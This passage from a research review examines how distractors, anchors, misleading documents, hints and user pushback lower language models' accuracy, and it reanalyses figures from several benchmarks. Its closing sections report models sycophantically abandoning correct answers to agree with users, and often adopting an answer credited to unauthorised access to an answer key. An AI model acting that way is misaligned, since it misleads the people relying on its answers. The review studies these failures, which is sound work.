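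A small model cannot pass by producing nonsense, because it must also complete the main task. But the main results include only texts with fragments, so they don't show how accurate each model is on clean texts. If larger models do these tasks better on clean texts, as seems likely, the fragments hurt their performance even more than the pass rates suggest. A more direct test of whether models find the fragments would ask each one to list the instructions in a document before giving it the main task. If small models failed to find them, their high pass rates would have little practical value, since they might overlook a user's real instructions too.

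A model can detect a fragment without following it. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, raised the pass rates of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without harming its general ability to follow instructions.

### An easier wrong task

Researchers had seen similar reversals before. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest launched in 2022, collected tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones, eleven of which won prizes. McKenzie and colleagues traced some of the failures to models doing an easier task contained in the intended one. For example, one winning entry added a "not" to multiple-choice questions. A small model can only guess. A somewhat larger model has learned to answer the question but overlooks the "not", so it scores below chance. A model that also understands the negation can choose the correct option.

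Wei and colleagues then tested models with up to 540 billion parameters. On six of the eleven tasks, accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, falling at first and then rising in the largest models. Accuracy kept falling with size on only four tasks. They suggest that models first learn to do an easier but wrong task, and only larger models learn to ignore it and do the intended one.

DistractionIF may work in the same way, since carrying out every visible instruction is easier than keeping track of which ones come from the user. The commercial models and the largest Qwen3 model with reasoning did better, which would fit the rising half of a U-shaped curve. However, these models also differ from the others in training and design, so their results can't show that size alone would reverse the decline.

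### Mistakes and padding in a worked solution

Other evidence shows that more capable models handle bad input better, though how much better depends on what is wrong with it. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the beginning of a worked solution to a school arithmetic problem and asked them to finish it. They compared accuracy after a correct beginning with accuracy after a beginning altered in one of five ways, using 100 problems for each. Their robustness score is accuracy after an altered beginning divided by accuracy after a correct one, so a score of 1 means no loss.

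| Change to the worked solution | Average accuracy, original (%) | Average accuracy, altered (%) | Gain in robustness per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 96.4 | 78.4 | 0.194 |
| Different unit | 94.8 | 86.2 | 0.065 |
| Missing steps | 95.2 | 93.0 | 0.031 |
| False claim credited to the problem's author | 96.4 | 93.5 | 0.026 |
| Unnecessary extra information | 97.8 | 97.4 | 0.006 |

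Model size helped most against wrong calculations. The accuracy of Ministral 3B, which has 3 billion parameters, fell from 80% to 22% because it often built on the wrong number, while Qwen3-235B's fell only from 99% to 96%. Changed units still hurt some strong models, including GPT-5.2, whose accuracy fell from 99% to 91%. Some of the answers marked wrong may not be real errors, since many questions didn't specify which unit to use.

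The extra information is closest to the distractors in GSM-IC, and hardly any model lost accuracy to it. This is limited evidence that models resist irrelevant context, because they could succeed by copying. Aravindan and Kejriwal kept the original solution intact and inserted unnecessary remarks into it. In their example about Rachel's age, the padded solution already gives the correct answer, 19, and adds that 19 is her favourite number. Accuracy was also so close to the ceiling that larger models had almost no room to do better.

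The slopes are rough estimates because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not publish the sizes of their models, so the researchers guessed 500 billion to 2 trillion parameters for most of them. All the problems came from the same school-level test, with solutions of three to ten steps, and the researchers say it is unclear whether these relationships hold for harder problems.

### Irrelevant facts in a changing argument

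*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested whether models can tell which new facts should change a conclusion. A program generates conversations about rules that hold unless an exception appears. For example, we can expect a bird to fly until we learn that it is a penguin, but a fact about penguins should not change what we conclude about sparrows. The program uses invented words such as "Kitylu" and "Atool", so models can't rely on what they know about real animals. It adds one fact at a time, asks whether the conclusion still holds and works out the correct answer using formal rules.

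The more capable models were clearly less distractible in conversations with branching categories, where some facts concern a different branch and should not affect the answer. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly changed its answer after 36% of these irrelevant facts, while GPT-5.1 and Gemma-4-31B did so after fewer than 1%. The irrelevant facts used the same kind of language as the relevant ones.

GPT-5.1 might simply tend to stick with its answers. In another type of conversation, about default rules, it withdrew a conclusion in only 3.5% of the cases where a new fact defeated it. But this tendency can't explain the whole difference, because Gemma-4-31B ignored irrelevant facts just as well and revised its conclusions about default rules far more often. Llama-3.1-8B often changed its answer when it should not have, and it handled facts that contradicted its answer much worse than facts that supported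 it.

Larger models can still misjudge some kinds of irrelevant facts. Some facts sounded negative but had no effect because an earlier fact had already defeated the conclusion. Llama-3.1-70B classified these facts as weakening the conclusion in 83.9% of cases, the highest rate of any model tested.

Sadhu and colleagues also varied difficulty, unlike the studies of factual questions (*Better and Worse with Scale*), document tasks (DistractionIF) and school problems (*Fragile Thoughts*). Hard conversations have deeper chains or hierarchies of rules than easy ones. On branching categories, accuracy fell from easy to hard conversations, from 96.6% to 80.3% for GPT-5.1 and from 60.2% to 39.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-5.1's advantage was about as large on hard conversations (41 percentage points) as on easy ones (36 points).

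However, these scores combine relevant and irrelevant facts, and the rates of 36% and under 1% do not distinguish easy conversations from hard ones. A model could score lower on hard conversations because it follows long chains of rules poorly, even if irrelevant facts distract it no more than they do in easy ones. To separate the two causes, an experiment has to vary the number of reasoning steps and the number of distractors independently.

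## How the number of reasoning steps changes the damage

GSM-DC, a benchmark of computer-generated arithmetic problems, varies both the number of reasoning steps and the number of distractors. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used it in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* to give the most direct answer so far to whether distraction grows with difficulty. They concluded that the number of steps determines how fast errors increase as distractors are added, while a model's capability determines how many errors it makes when there are few distractors. If so, a more capable model would make fewer errors on hard problems with few distractors, but its errors would increase at the same rate as a weaker model's as more were added. Their published figures support only part of this conclusion.

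### How GSM-DC builds a problem

A program first generates a graph in which each node is a quantity and each arrow means that one quantity is needed to calculate another. The arrows never form a loop, which lets the program order the quantities so that each depends only on earlier ones. The quantities that lead to the answer form the solution path.

The program then adds distractors as nodes off that path. A distractor may depend on quantities in the solution, but the solution never depends on a distractor, so the added material can't change the answer. This avoids the doubt about whether the clauses in GSM-NoOp could change it. Finally, the program uses templates to turn the graph into sentences and shuffles the distractors among the relevant ones.

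One of the researchers' examples, slightly reworded, contains these facts:

- Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets.
- Engineering Campus has 4 T&T Supermarkets.
- Science Park has one more Zion Market than Arts Campus has T&T Supermarkets.
- The number of Seafood Supermarkets on Arts Campus is the sum of Science Park's Zion Markets and Arts Campus's T&T Supermarkets and Meat Markets.
- Arts Campus has 4 times as many Meat Markets as Science Park has Zion Markets.

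The question is how many Meat Markets Arts Campus has. The solution starts with 3 T&T Supermarkets, which gives 4 Zion Markets and then 4 × 4 = 16 Meat Markets. GSM-DC keeps numbers small by using arithmetic modulo 5, where only the remainder after division by 5 counts, so the answer is 1. The facts about Engineering Campus and the Seafood Supermarkets are distractors. The Seafood Supermarkets fact is more tempting because it uses every quantity in the solution.

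Another program marks the model's written solution in three ways. Step accuracy requires every equation to be correct and to use only quantities that the model has already defined. Path accuracy requires the model to use all the necessary quantities and no others, even if its arithmetic is wrong. Answer accuracy requires only that the final number be correct. A model that unnecessarily calculates the number of Seafood Supermarkets but still gets the right answer therefore fails on path accuracy and passes on answer accuracy.

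Step accuracy also counts errors unrelated to distraction. In one problem, GPT-4o-mini followed the correct path but calculated 3 − 4 modulo 5 as 0 instead of 4.

### Accuracy with one distractor and with fifteen

Yang and colleagues tested six models on problems with two to five steps and one to fifteen distractors, using 100 problems for each condition. The prompt included five worked examples and a background passage describing how the quantities were related. All six models became less accurate as the number of distractors grew. For the five-step problems, the researchers give these step accuracies, from which the other columns follow:

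| Model | One distractor (%) | Fifteen distractors (%) | Absolute drop (points) | Relative drop | Change in log-odds of average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-Beta | 43 | 19 | 24 | 56% | −1.17 |
| GPT-4.1 | 26 | 2 | 24 | 92% | −2.85 |

The 2% figure is not GPT-4.1's answer accuracy, which stayed relatively high and was less sensitive to distractors, perhaps partly because answers are computed modulo 5 and a random guess is correct one time in five. The experiment had no condition without distractors, so it measures the effect of adding fourteen more to a problem that already has one. The first distractor might account for some of the low starting accuracy. The researchers left reasoning models to future work.

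### Checking the power law

To compare problems with different numbers of reasoning steps, Yang and colleagues describe the error rate E as a power law, E ∝ m^δ, where m is the number of distractors and a larger δ means that errors grow faster. For Grok-3-Beta, they report a δ of about 0.11 at two steps and 0.49 at five, so doubling the number of distractors would increase the error rate by 8% on two-step problems and by 40% on five-step problems. GPT-4.1 had a similar δ but more errors throughout, so the researchers concluded that the number of steps determines how fast errors grow as distractors are added, while the model's capability determines the error rate it starts from.

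The exponent of 0.49 doesn't match the step accuracies in the table. Grok-3-Beta's error rate rose from 57% to 81% when the number of distractors increased fifteenfold. That is a factor of 1.42, which implies an exponent of 0.13. An exponent of 0.49 would have raised the error rate to an impossible 215%.

Chance variation in 100 problems is too small to explain the gap. If both error rates were off by two standard errors in the most favourable direction, the exponent would still be only 0.23. The points between one and fifteen distractors can't explain it either. If errors rose steadily between the endpoints, an ordinary fit through all fifteen points would give at most about 0.19.

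Yang and colleagues do not state which score they fitted or over what range of distractor counts. An exponent of 0.49 is possible over the full range only if the error rate with one distractor was below 27%, which may be the case if the score was answer accuracy. The exponent could also describe a shorter range. Until someone refits the data, its rise from 0.11 to 0.49 is weak evidence that more reasoning steps increase sensitivity to distractors.

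Because error rates cannot exceed 100%, comparing the models' exponents is also unreliable. GPT-4.1 started with an error rate of 74%, so its exponent over fifteen distractors could not exceed 0.11. Its endpoints give 0.10, close to Grok-3-Beta's 0.13. In log-odds, however, its accuracy fell more than twice as far as Grok-3-Beta's. This suggests that the two models differed in sensitivity to distractors as well as in starting error rate. GPT-4.1's final score rests on two correct solutions, but if its true final accuracy was 5%, the log-odds shift would be −1.9, still larger than Grok-3-Beta's.

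It is harder to tell whether the shift in log-odds grows with the number of reasoning steps, because the researchers give exact accuracies only for five steps. The reported exponent for two steps, 0.11, implies that Grok-3-Beta's error rate rose by a factor of 1.35. The log-odds of a correct solution therefore fell by 0.34 if the error rate started at 10%, or by 0.46 if it started at 30%. Both are well below the fall of 1.17 at five steps. That would support the view that irrelevant context has a stronger effect on longer problems, but only if the two-step exponent describes step accuracy over the full range, and the five-step exponent evidently does not.

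### How small losses add up

Distractors can lower accuracy more on longer solutions even if they affect each step equally. If steps fail independently and a solution is correct only when every step is correct, Grok-3-Beta's accuracies of 43% and 19% on five-step problems correspond to 84% and 72% per step.

The same loss per step would reduce accuracy on two-step problems from 71% to 51%, a log-odds shift of −0.85. On ten-step problems, accuracy would fall from 18% to 4%. This would be a larger log-odds shift, −1.80, but a smaller drop in percentage points than at five steps.

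This calculation is only illustrative, since a model that misreads one sentence may well make related errors later. But it shows that adding steps can increase the damage to a whole solution without making the model more distractible at any single step. With equal losses per step, the disputed exponent for the error rate would fall from 0.19 at two steps to 0.13 at five, so a real rise to 0.49 would mean that each step had become more vulnerable. Scoring the steps one by one would settle whether this happened, which an all-or-nothing score cannot do.

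### When distractors replace relevant steps

*CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 reasoning models on much longer puzzles. Each puzzle describes several people and then changes their attributes through a series of statements, such as "The people wearing green socks listen to electronic music." The model must then say, for example, what colour socks Brent is wearing at the end. Statements that change Brent's attributes are relevant, and those that change only other people's are distractors. The study varied the total number of statements from 20 to 250, the share of relevant ones from 5% to 95%, and a difficulty index from 1 to 10, which sets the number of people, attributes and conditions.

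Length reduced accuracy the most. As the number of statements rose from 20 to 50, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy fell from 71% to 40%, while GPT-5's fell only from 100% to 98%. At the highest difficulty setting, GPT-5 still scored 82%, while the weakest models scored 10–15%.

Accuracy on the puzzles first fell and then rose as the share of distractors grew. This is probably because the total length stays fixed, so each added distractor replaces a relevant statement. A puzzle of 100 statements has 95 relevant steps at the lowest share of distractors and five at the highest. Distractors also take work to dismiss. For example, a model has to check whether Brent is wearing green socks before it can ignore a statement about people who are.

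This design can show that strong models handle long and cluttered puzzles better, but it doesn't isolate how much adding distractors hurts performance when the chain of reasoning stays the same. Kaiser and colleagues also limited input and output to a combined 32,000 tokens, which may have cut short some attempts at the longest puzzles.

### The same problem, presented differently

Gupta and colleagues kept the length of the chain fixed in their benchmark, CogLoadBench, which has three families of problems. In the context family, a model follows a five-step chain of invented materials, in which Wesalu becomes Wigaha, Wigaha becomes Huna, and so on. The math family consists of short word problems. In the analogy family, a model sees pairs such as "nevada : ho" and "las vegas : !ho", infers that the rule is to add an exclamation mark, and applies it to a new pair.

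The researchers changed five features of how the problems were presented, one at a time: the number of distractors, their similarity to the target problem, whether there was a second task, the order of the statements, and whether the text stated a detail or left the model to infer it. They tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on 200 problems for each feature.

In the second-task results, performance appears to drop more on uncertain tasks. The extra task was to remember three words, count how often "the" appeared, or multiply 34 by 26. It leaves the main problem unchanged, though it isn't strictly a distractor because the model has to do it.

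| Second task | Analogy accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Change in log-odds | Context accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | – | – | 97.2 | – | – |
| Memory | 38.5 | 6.5 | −0.27 | 95.9 | 1.3 | −0.39 |
| Counting | 40.8 | 4.2 | −0.17 | 94.8 | 2.4 | −0.64 |
| Multiplication | 38.6 | 6.4 | −0.26 | 94.3 | 2.9 | −0.74 |

The analogies lost more percentage points in every row, but the context problems lost more in log-odds. The ceiling effect can therefore explain why the context problems, the easier family, appeared robust, though log-odds calculated from averages are only a rough guide.

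The 45% accuracy on analogies comes from prompts that already contained four other analogies as distractors. With no distractors the models solved 75.5%, and with nineteen they solved 38.3%, a log-odds shift of −1.60. Adding nineteen distractors to context problems reduced accuracy only from 93.3% to 90.8%, a shift of −0.34. The ceiling effect is not enough to explain this difference. Gupta and colleagues attribute it to what the distractors contain. An extra analogy offers another rule that the model might apply, whereas an extra word problem is just something to ignore.

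The three Qwen3 models show how much this matters for capability:

| Model | Math, no distractors (%) | Math, 49 distractors (%) | Change in log-odds | Analogy, no distractors (%) | Analogy, 19 distractors (%) | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96.5 | 80.0 | −1.93 | 54.5 | 31.0 | −0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.0 | 83.5 | −1.13 | 56.5 | 36.5 | −0.82 |
| Qwen3-14B | 92.5 | 91.0 | −0.20 | 98.0 | 50.0 | −3.89 |

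On the math problems, all three models scored above 90% without distractors, but adding them reduced the largest model's accuracy far less than the smallest's. Greater certainty can't explain this, because the largest model had the lowest accuracy without distractors. It seems to be better at ignoring unrelated word problems. The same model solved nearly all the analogies without distractors but only half when shown examples of a competing rule, so its high initial accuracy did little to protect it.

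The smaller models' apparent resistance on the analogies is partly a floor effect. The prompt lists three possible rules, so a model that guesses among them would be right about a third of the time, and the two smaller models' accuracy had little room to drop.

Some of the analogy errors may come from ambiguity rather than distraction. When the distractors used the same kind of relation as the target but a different rule, average accuracy fell from 52.3% to 21.0%. The prompt tells models to ignore the numbers that label the examples, and little else seems to indicate which rule a new pair should follow. The intended rule is clearer when the distractors are about a different subject, because a question about cities should follow the examples about cities.

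The order of the statements may also explain part of the damage in GSM-DC. When Gupta and colleagues mixed the sentences of ten math problems together without adding any material, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 55.1%. Adding 49 complete problems in their normal order lowered accuracy by only 14 points. GSM-DC scatters its distractors among the relevant sentences, so each extra distractor can push two connected steps further apart. Putting the same distractors in a block at the end would show how much of the loss comes from this separation.

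CogLoadBench does not fully show how the number of reasoning steps changes the damage, because every context problem has five steps and the three families differ in much more than difficulty. Gupta and colleagues did write harder versions of some problems, for example by replacing "63 stickers" with "7 boxes of 9 stickers each", and average math accuracy fell from 85.0% to 68.1%. They used these versions to test a score that estimates how badly presented a prompt is from a model's internal activity. The harder math problems moved that score by only 6% of the gap between well and badly presented prompts, so difficulty and bad presentation seem to affect internal activity differently. But the researchers do not report accuracy on the easy and hard versions with and without distractors, which is needed to tell whether distractors do more damage on harder problems.

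They also tested stronger models on real documents, scoring each answer by how closely its words matched a reference. On questions about scientific papers, adding six unrelated papers lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by about 15 points and those of two Qwen3 models by about 30, from similar starting scores. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had hardly any advantage over the Qwen3 models when the task was to find a clause among 49 excerpts from other contracts, where all of them lost between 24 and 29 points.

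### Longer lists without longer reasoning

A task can also become longer without requiring deeper reasoning. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, lengthened the Stroop task by asking models to name the colours of lists of words. According to Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, when the words didn't match their colours, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91% with five words to 57% with ten and 15% with forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained stable up to twenty words but fell to 24% at forty. Accuracy stayed very high when words and colours matched, so length alone did not cause the drop.

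Both models date from 2024. The journal version, published in 2026, reports similar results for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5. Those models are from 2025, so the finding may not hold for the strongest current models.

On the individual trials in *CogBattery*, models with at least 27 billion parameters repeated the mismatched word 9 percentage points more often than humans did, compared with 33 points across all models. If the results for long lists are right, a model can pass a short test like this and still fail when it has to resist the same distraction forty times. However, a model can name the fortieth colour correctly even if it got the thirty-ninth wrong, so these lists test whether it can keep resisting a distractor, rather than how a longer chain of reasoning affects it.

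## Irrelevant numbers and misleading hints when the model is unsure

A question can be hard without requiring many steps. Estimating how many fjords Norway has takes only one step, but a model that never learned the figure has to guess. Researchers can use such questions to study how uncertainty affects distraction while keeping the number of steps about the same.

### The anchoring index

To measure how strongly a number pulls on estimates, researchers ask the same question after a high anchor and after a low one. The anchoring index is

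(median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

In an invented example, a model first says whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, then estimates the number. Its median estimate over many runs is 1,600. When the anchor is 500 instead, its median estimate is 1,000. The estimates differ by 600 and the anchors by 2,000, so the index is 0.3. An index of 0 means the choice of anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, put the usual human index at about 0.4 to 0.6.

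The index measures influence, not accuracy. A model that answered "40 fjords" after every anchor would score 0.

### Known facts and invented quantities

An anchor's effect seems to depend heavily on what the model already knows. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) asked gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, estimation questions about general knowledge and about invented commodities. On general knowledge, the median anchoring index was 0.000 in all six versions of the prompt, which differed in the personality they assigned to the model and in whether they named the experiment as a study of anchoring. On invented commodities, the median was 0.90 to 1.01, meaning the model essentially repeated the anchor.

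Following a number can be reasonable when the model has no other information. Nobody knows the weight of an invented commodity, and someone who asks whether it weighs more or less than 40 kilograms might have chosen 40 because it is close to the truth. Bose considers this explanation as plausible as bias. The model also rejected implausibly small anchors in 3–4% of trials with invented quantities, giving estimates many orders of magnitude larger.

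The experiment covers one model and few questions. Each version had about 160 trials, apparently eight questions repeated 20 times. A median of zero could also hide anchoring in a minority of trials. Bose did not test questions on which the model had partial knowledge, where people still follow anchors to some degree. The results therefore cover the two extremes but don't show how an anchor's effect changes between them.

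### Random numbers and reliable sources

A number is evidence only if its source might know the answer. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) presented the same numbers either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as figures from a reliable source. Each of the 50 questions had a factual answer, and the numbers were the true value multiplied by 1.5 (the high anchor) or divided by 1.5 (the low anchor).

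Jhang used a version of the index that divides the logarithm of the ratio between the two estimates by the logarithm of the ratio between the two anchors. The high anchor was 2.25 times the low one, so an index of 0.5 means the estimate after the high anchor was 1.5 times the estimate after the low one.

When Qwen3-8B was given random numbers and answered without reasoning first, its average index was 0.95, which corresponds to estimates that differ by a factor of more than two. Nothing in the prompt suggested that these numbers were informative, so this looks like a real error. The index for gpt-oss-120B was 0.04, a difference of about 3%, and the indices for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were also small.

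Some of these models may have resisted the random numbers only because they knew the answers. In a preliminary check, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash already knew too many answers, so Jhang ran no formal anchoring tests on them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120B passed the check, and Jhang found no reliable shift toward the random numbers in either model's formal tests. This suggests that gpt-oss-120B can ignore a number that gives no evidence about the answer even when its knowledge is incomplete, although it followed nearly every anchor on Bose's invented quantities.

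That resistance depended on the answer format. When the prompt asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, the index for gpt-oss-120B rose from 0.04 to 0.20, while Qwen3-8B's fell from 0.95 to 0.34. The models also differed in how they responded to the reliable source. Ignoring that source is not necessarily a fault, because both of its figures were wrong and following them would make a correct answer worse.

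### Does reasoning weaken anchoring?

Huang and colleagues tested eleven models on questions whose answers the models did not know. In 60 questions, the model first compared the quantity with an anchor. In another 40, an irrelevant sentence such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" came before the question. They ran most questions 100 times per condition. They counted a comparison question as anchored if the effect was statistically significant and the index was above 0.4. They counted a question with an irrelevant sentence as anchored if the estimate changed significantly and by more than 20% on average.

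| Model | Average index, comparison questions | Comparison questions anchored (%) | Questions after irrelevant sentences anchored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.463 | 43.3 | 35.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.475 | 48.3 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 36.7 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.278 | 31.7 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 0.321 | 33.3 | 5.0 |

The two reasoning models had the lowest overall anchoring rates, but their advantage over GPT-4o on comparison questions was only two or three questions out of 60. After irrelevant sentences, Qwen3 did better than GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse. The models also differ in size and training, so the table can't show how much reasoning itself contributed.

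A more direct test is to vary how much the same model reasons. Huang and colleagues told two small models to set out a standard for their answer before giving it. The share of anchored questions fell from 34.7% to 24.7% in Llama-3.1-8B but stayed at about 40% in Qwen2.5-7B. In Qwen, fewer comparison questions were anchored, but the share of questions counted as anchored by irrelevant sentences rose from 35% to 50%. That second measure counts any change in the estimate, even one away from the irrelevant number, so less stable answers may explain part of the rise. Telling the models to think carefully reduced anchoring in neither model.

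Earlier findings also conflict. Jhang reports that Takenami and colleagues found less anchoring in reasoning models during simulated price negotiations, while Lou and Sun found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even when they reasoned step by step.

### Confidence and post-training

Owusu and Feldman conclude in *Anchoring depends on confidence and post-training in language models* (ACL 2026) that a model's confidence in an answer predicts its resistance to anchors better than its accuracy does. They found that models could resist anchors when they were confidently wrong, but remained susceptible when their confidence was low, even if they were accurate.

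Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, compared two models before and after post-training, the training that follows learning to predict text and includes instruction tuning. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine numerical options, including the correct answer and two irrelevant numbers, called anchors. Before each question, they put a sentence about a slot machine that contained either an anchor or a row of Xs. They then measured how much the correct option's logit lead over the anchor shrank and how far the model's average estimate moved towards the anchor.

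| Model | Lead lost, low / high anchor (logits) | Movement towards low / high anchor (% of the range of options) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 1.28 / 2.29 | 11.2 / 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 3.69 / 7.10 | 14.1 / 20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.12 / 0.31 | 3.5 / 4.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.78 / 1.41 | 6.3 / 2.3 |

Measured in logits, anchors had roughly three times as much effect, or more, on the tuned models as on the untuned ones. But the tuned models' estimates moved only somewhat further, and Llama's moved less after tuning when the anchor was high. This is probably because instruction tuning also makes a model favour its preferred answer more strongly, as De Marez and colleagues found when studying social pressure, so a much larger change in logits may be needed to change the estimate. All four models are small, and post-training may affect larger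 ones differently.

### False statements in a document

Unlike an irrelevant number, a document that states a wrong answer appears to settle the question. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, studied this problem because many chatbots search for documents before they answer. They collected 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news, and altered the answers in the accompanying documents. For example, GPT-4o's own answer for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation was 20 mg, although the original document gave 30 mg. It switched to 45 mg when an altered document gave that dose, but kept its own answer when the document gave 300 mg.

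The researchers could read the probability of the answer given without a document for three of the six models, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. In all six subject areas, models adopted the document's answer less often when their own answer had been more probable. The slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45, so adoption fell by 1 to 4.5 percentage points for every 10 points of extra confidence. Even at the steepest slope, adoption would be only 45 points lower at complete confidence than at no confidence.

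More capable models weren't always better at resisting misleading documents. When its own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o chose the document's answer 61% of the time, almost as often as GPT-3.5 (63%) and about twice as often as Claude Opus (31%). However, the prompt told the models to use the document, so some of these errors came from following instructions. GPT-4 followed documents less often when the prompt encouraged it to use its own judgement, and its confidence then had more effect on whether it followed them.

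Two years later, Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, found a similar pattern in newer models. The study used 450 factual questions, such as who directed a given film, and divided them into three equal groups by the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views. Each model first answered a question without help. The next message gave a false answer, attributed it to a new source that disagreed, and repeated the question.

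| Model | Followed the false answer: obscure subjects (%) | Middle group (%) | Famous subjects (%) | Effect of page views on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3 | 88.0 | 71.7 | −0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6 | 86.0 | 71.0 | −0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0 | 97.3 | 94.5 | −0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4 | 52.0 | 43.4 | −0.38 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6 | 78.7 | 53.8 | −0.45 |

The last column shows how much the log-odds of following the false answer change when page views rise by a factor of about 2.7. The values between −0.38 and −0.50 mean the odds fall by 31–40% with each such rise. The evidence is clear for four of the five models. Gemini has the largest coefficient, but its rates in the three groups hardly differ, and its effect was no longer statistically significant when Jeripity Venkata treated responses that matched neither answer as a separate outcome.

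In four of the five models, the effect of a subject's fame nearly disappeared when the false statement came before the question and the model had not yet answered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, for example, followed the statement in 97–100% of cases in all three groups. These models gave in so often that the test could show almost nothing about whether knowledge helped them resist. Llama 4 Maverick was the exception, following the statement on 94.7% of obscure subjects but only 72.0% of famous ones.

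Despite these high rates, the three commercial models could usually resist the false answer when warned. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata warned the models that the document might contain errors and told them to use their own knowledge. GPT-5.5 then followed the false answer in 6% of cases, Claude in 8% and Gemini in 12%, but Llama still followed it in 51% and DeepSeek in 71%. Fame mattered here too, as Claude followed the false answer on 12% of obscure subjects and no famous ones, though each group had only about 33 questions. The three commercial models therefore seem to assume by default that the user wants them to rely on a supplied statement.

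### Hints in reasoning models

Training a model to reason at length does not reliably stop it from following a misleading hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested twelve open-weight reasoning models on 300 questions from MMLU and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model saw each question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. One hint credited the answer to a Stanford professor, and another claimed that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. A hint counted as influential if the model switched from another option to the hinted one.

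The average influence rate ranged from 20.2% to 44.6%. The table shows the four least and the four most influenced models.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Answers changed to the hinted option (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 86.8 | 20.2 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 71.8 | 22.4 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 72.4 | 24.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 67.7 | 26.3 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 73.3 | 34.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.0 | 36.8 |
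| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.9 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84.6 | 44.6 |

DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M2.5 were almost equally accurate without hints, but hints changed DeepSeek-R1's answers twice as often. The larger OLMo model was both more accurate than the smaller one and more easily influenced by hints. The scoring slightly favours weak models, because a model that already chose the hinted option cannot switch to it. But if errors were spread evenly over the wrong options, this would affect only about a tenth of the questions even for OLMo-3-7B-Think, which is too few to explain the differences.

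Newer models were not consistently better either. Qwen3.5-27B followed hints more often than the older QwQ-32B from the same developer, but DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale followed them less often than the older DeepSeek-R1. Speciale's rate must be between 26% and 34%, its figures in the two halves of the table.

The kind of hint mattered at least as much as the model. Across all twelve models, the hint about unauthorised access changed roughly 54% of answers, the professor's opinion 34%, and a claim that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation 11%. The hint about unauthorised access also included an instruction to use the information, so it tested obedience as well as distraction. These rates combine easier MMLU questions with harder GPQA ones, so they do not show whether hints were more effective on the harder set.

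### Agreement with users on easy and hard questions

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong, on questions sorted by difficulty. It found that a user's opinion raised models' confidence more on harder questions. When the opinion was correct, whether it came from an external source and how certain the user sounded also mattered most on the hardest questions.

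Part of this vulnerability may come from questions with more than one defensible answer. When the researchers asked what kind of animal a water moccasin is, a wrong opinion changed the answer in 84% of cases. For such questions, the supposedly wrong opinion was sometimes a broader or narrower category, such as "reptile" instead of "snake", so agreeing with it is hardly a serious error.

*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) measured how often models, including GPT-5.4, switched to a user's suggestion, and separated a baseline rate of switching from the additional switching that came with greater uncertainty. Both were higher when the alternatives were plausible. Hard questions often have several plausible wrong answers, so a model might switch more often on them because the suggestions are more plausible, even if it is no more uncertain.

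The most relevant evidence on recent models comes from *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which covers eleven frontier models. It presented the same answer from a model with and without a line of pushback from the user. The pushback had a several times larger effect on questions where the model was already close to choosing a different answer. Yet in the most affected models, about half of the total effect came from questions they answered with certainty.

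These two findings are compatible if the model is certain of many more answers than it is unsure of. Suppose pushback changes 20% of the answers it is unsure of but only 5% of those it is certain of, and a test contains four times as many certain answers as unsure ones. Both groups then contain the same number of changed answers. A user who mostly asks easy questions could therefore see as many changed answers on easy questions as on hard ones, even though the answer to any given hard question is more likely to change.

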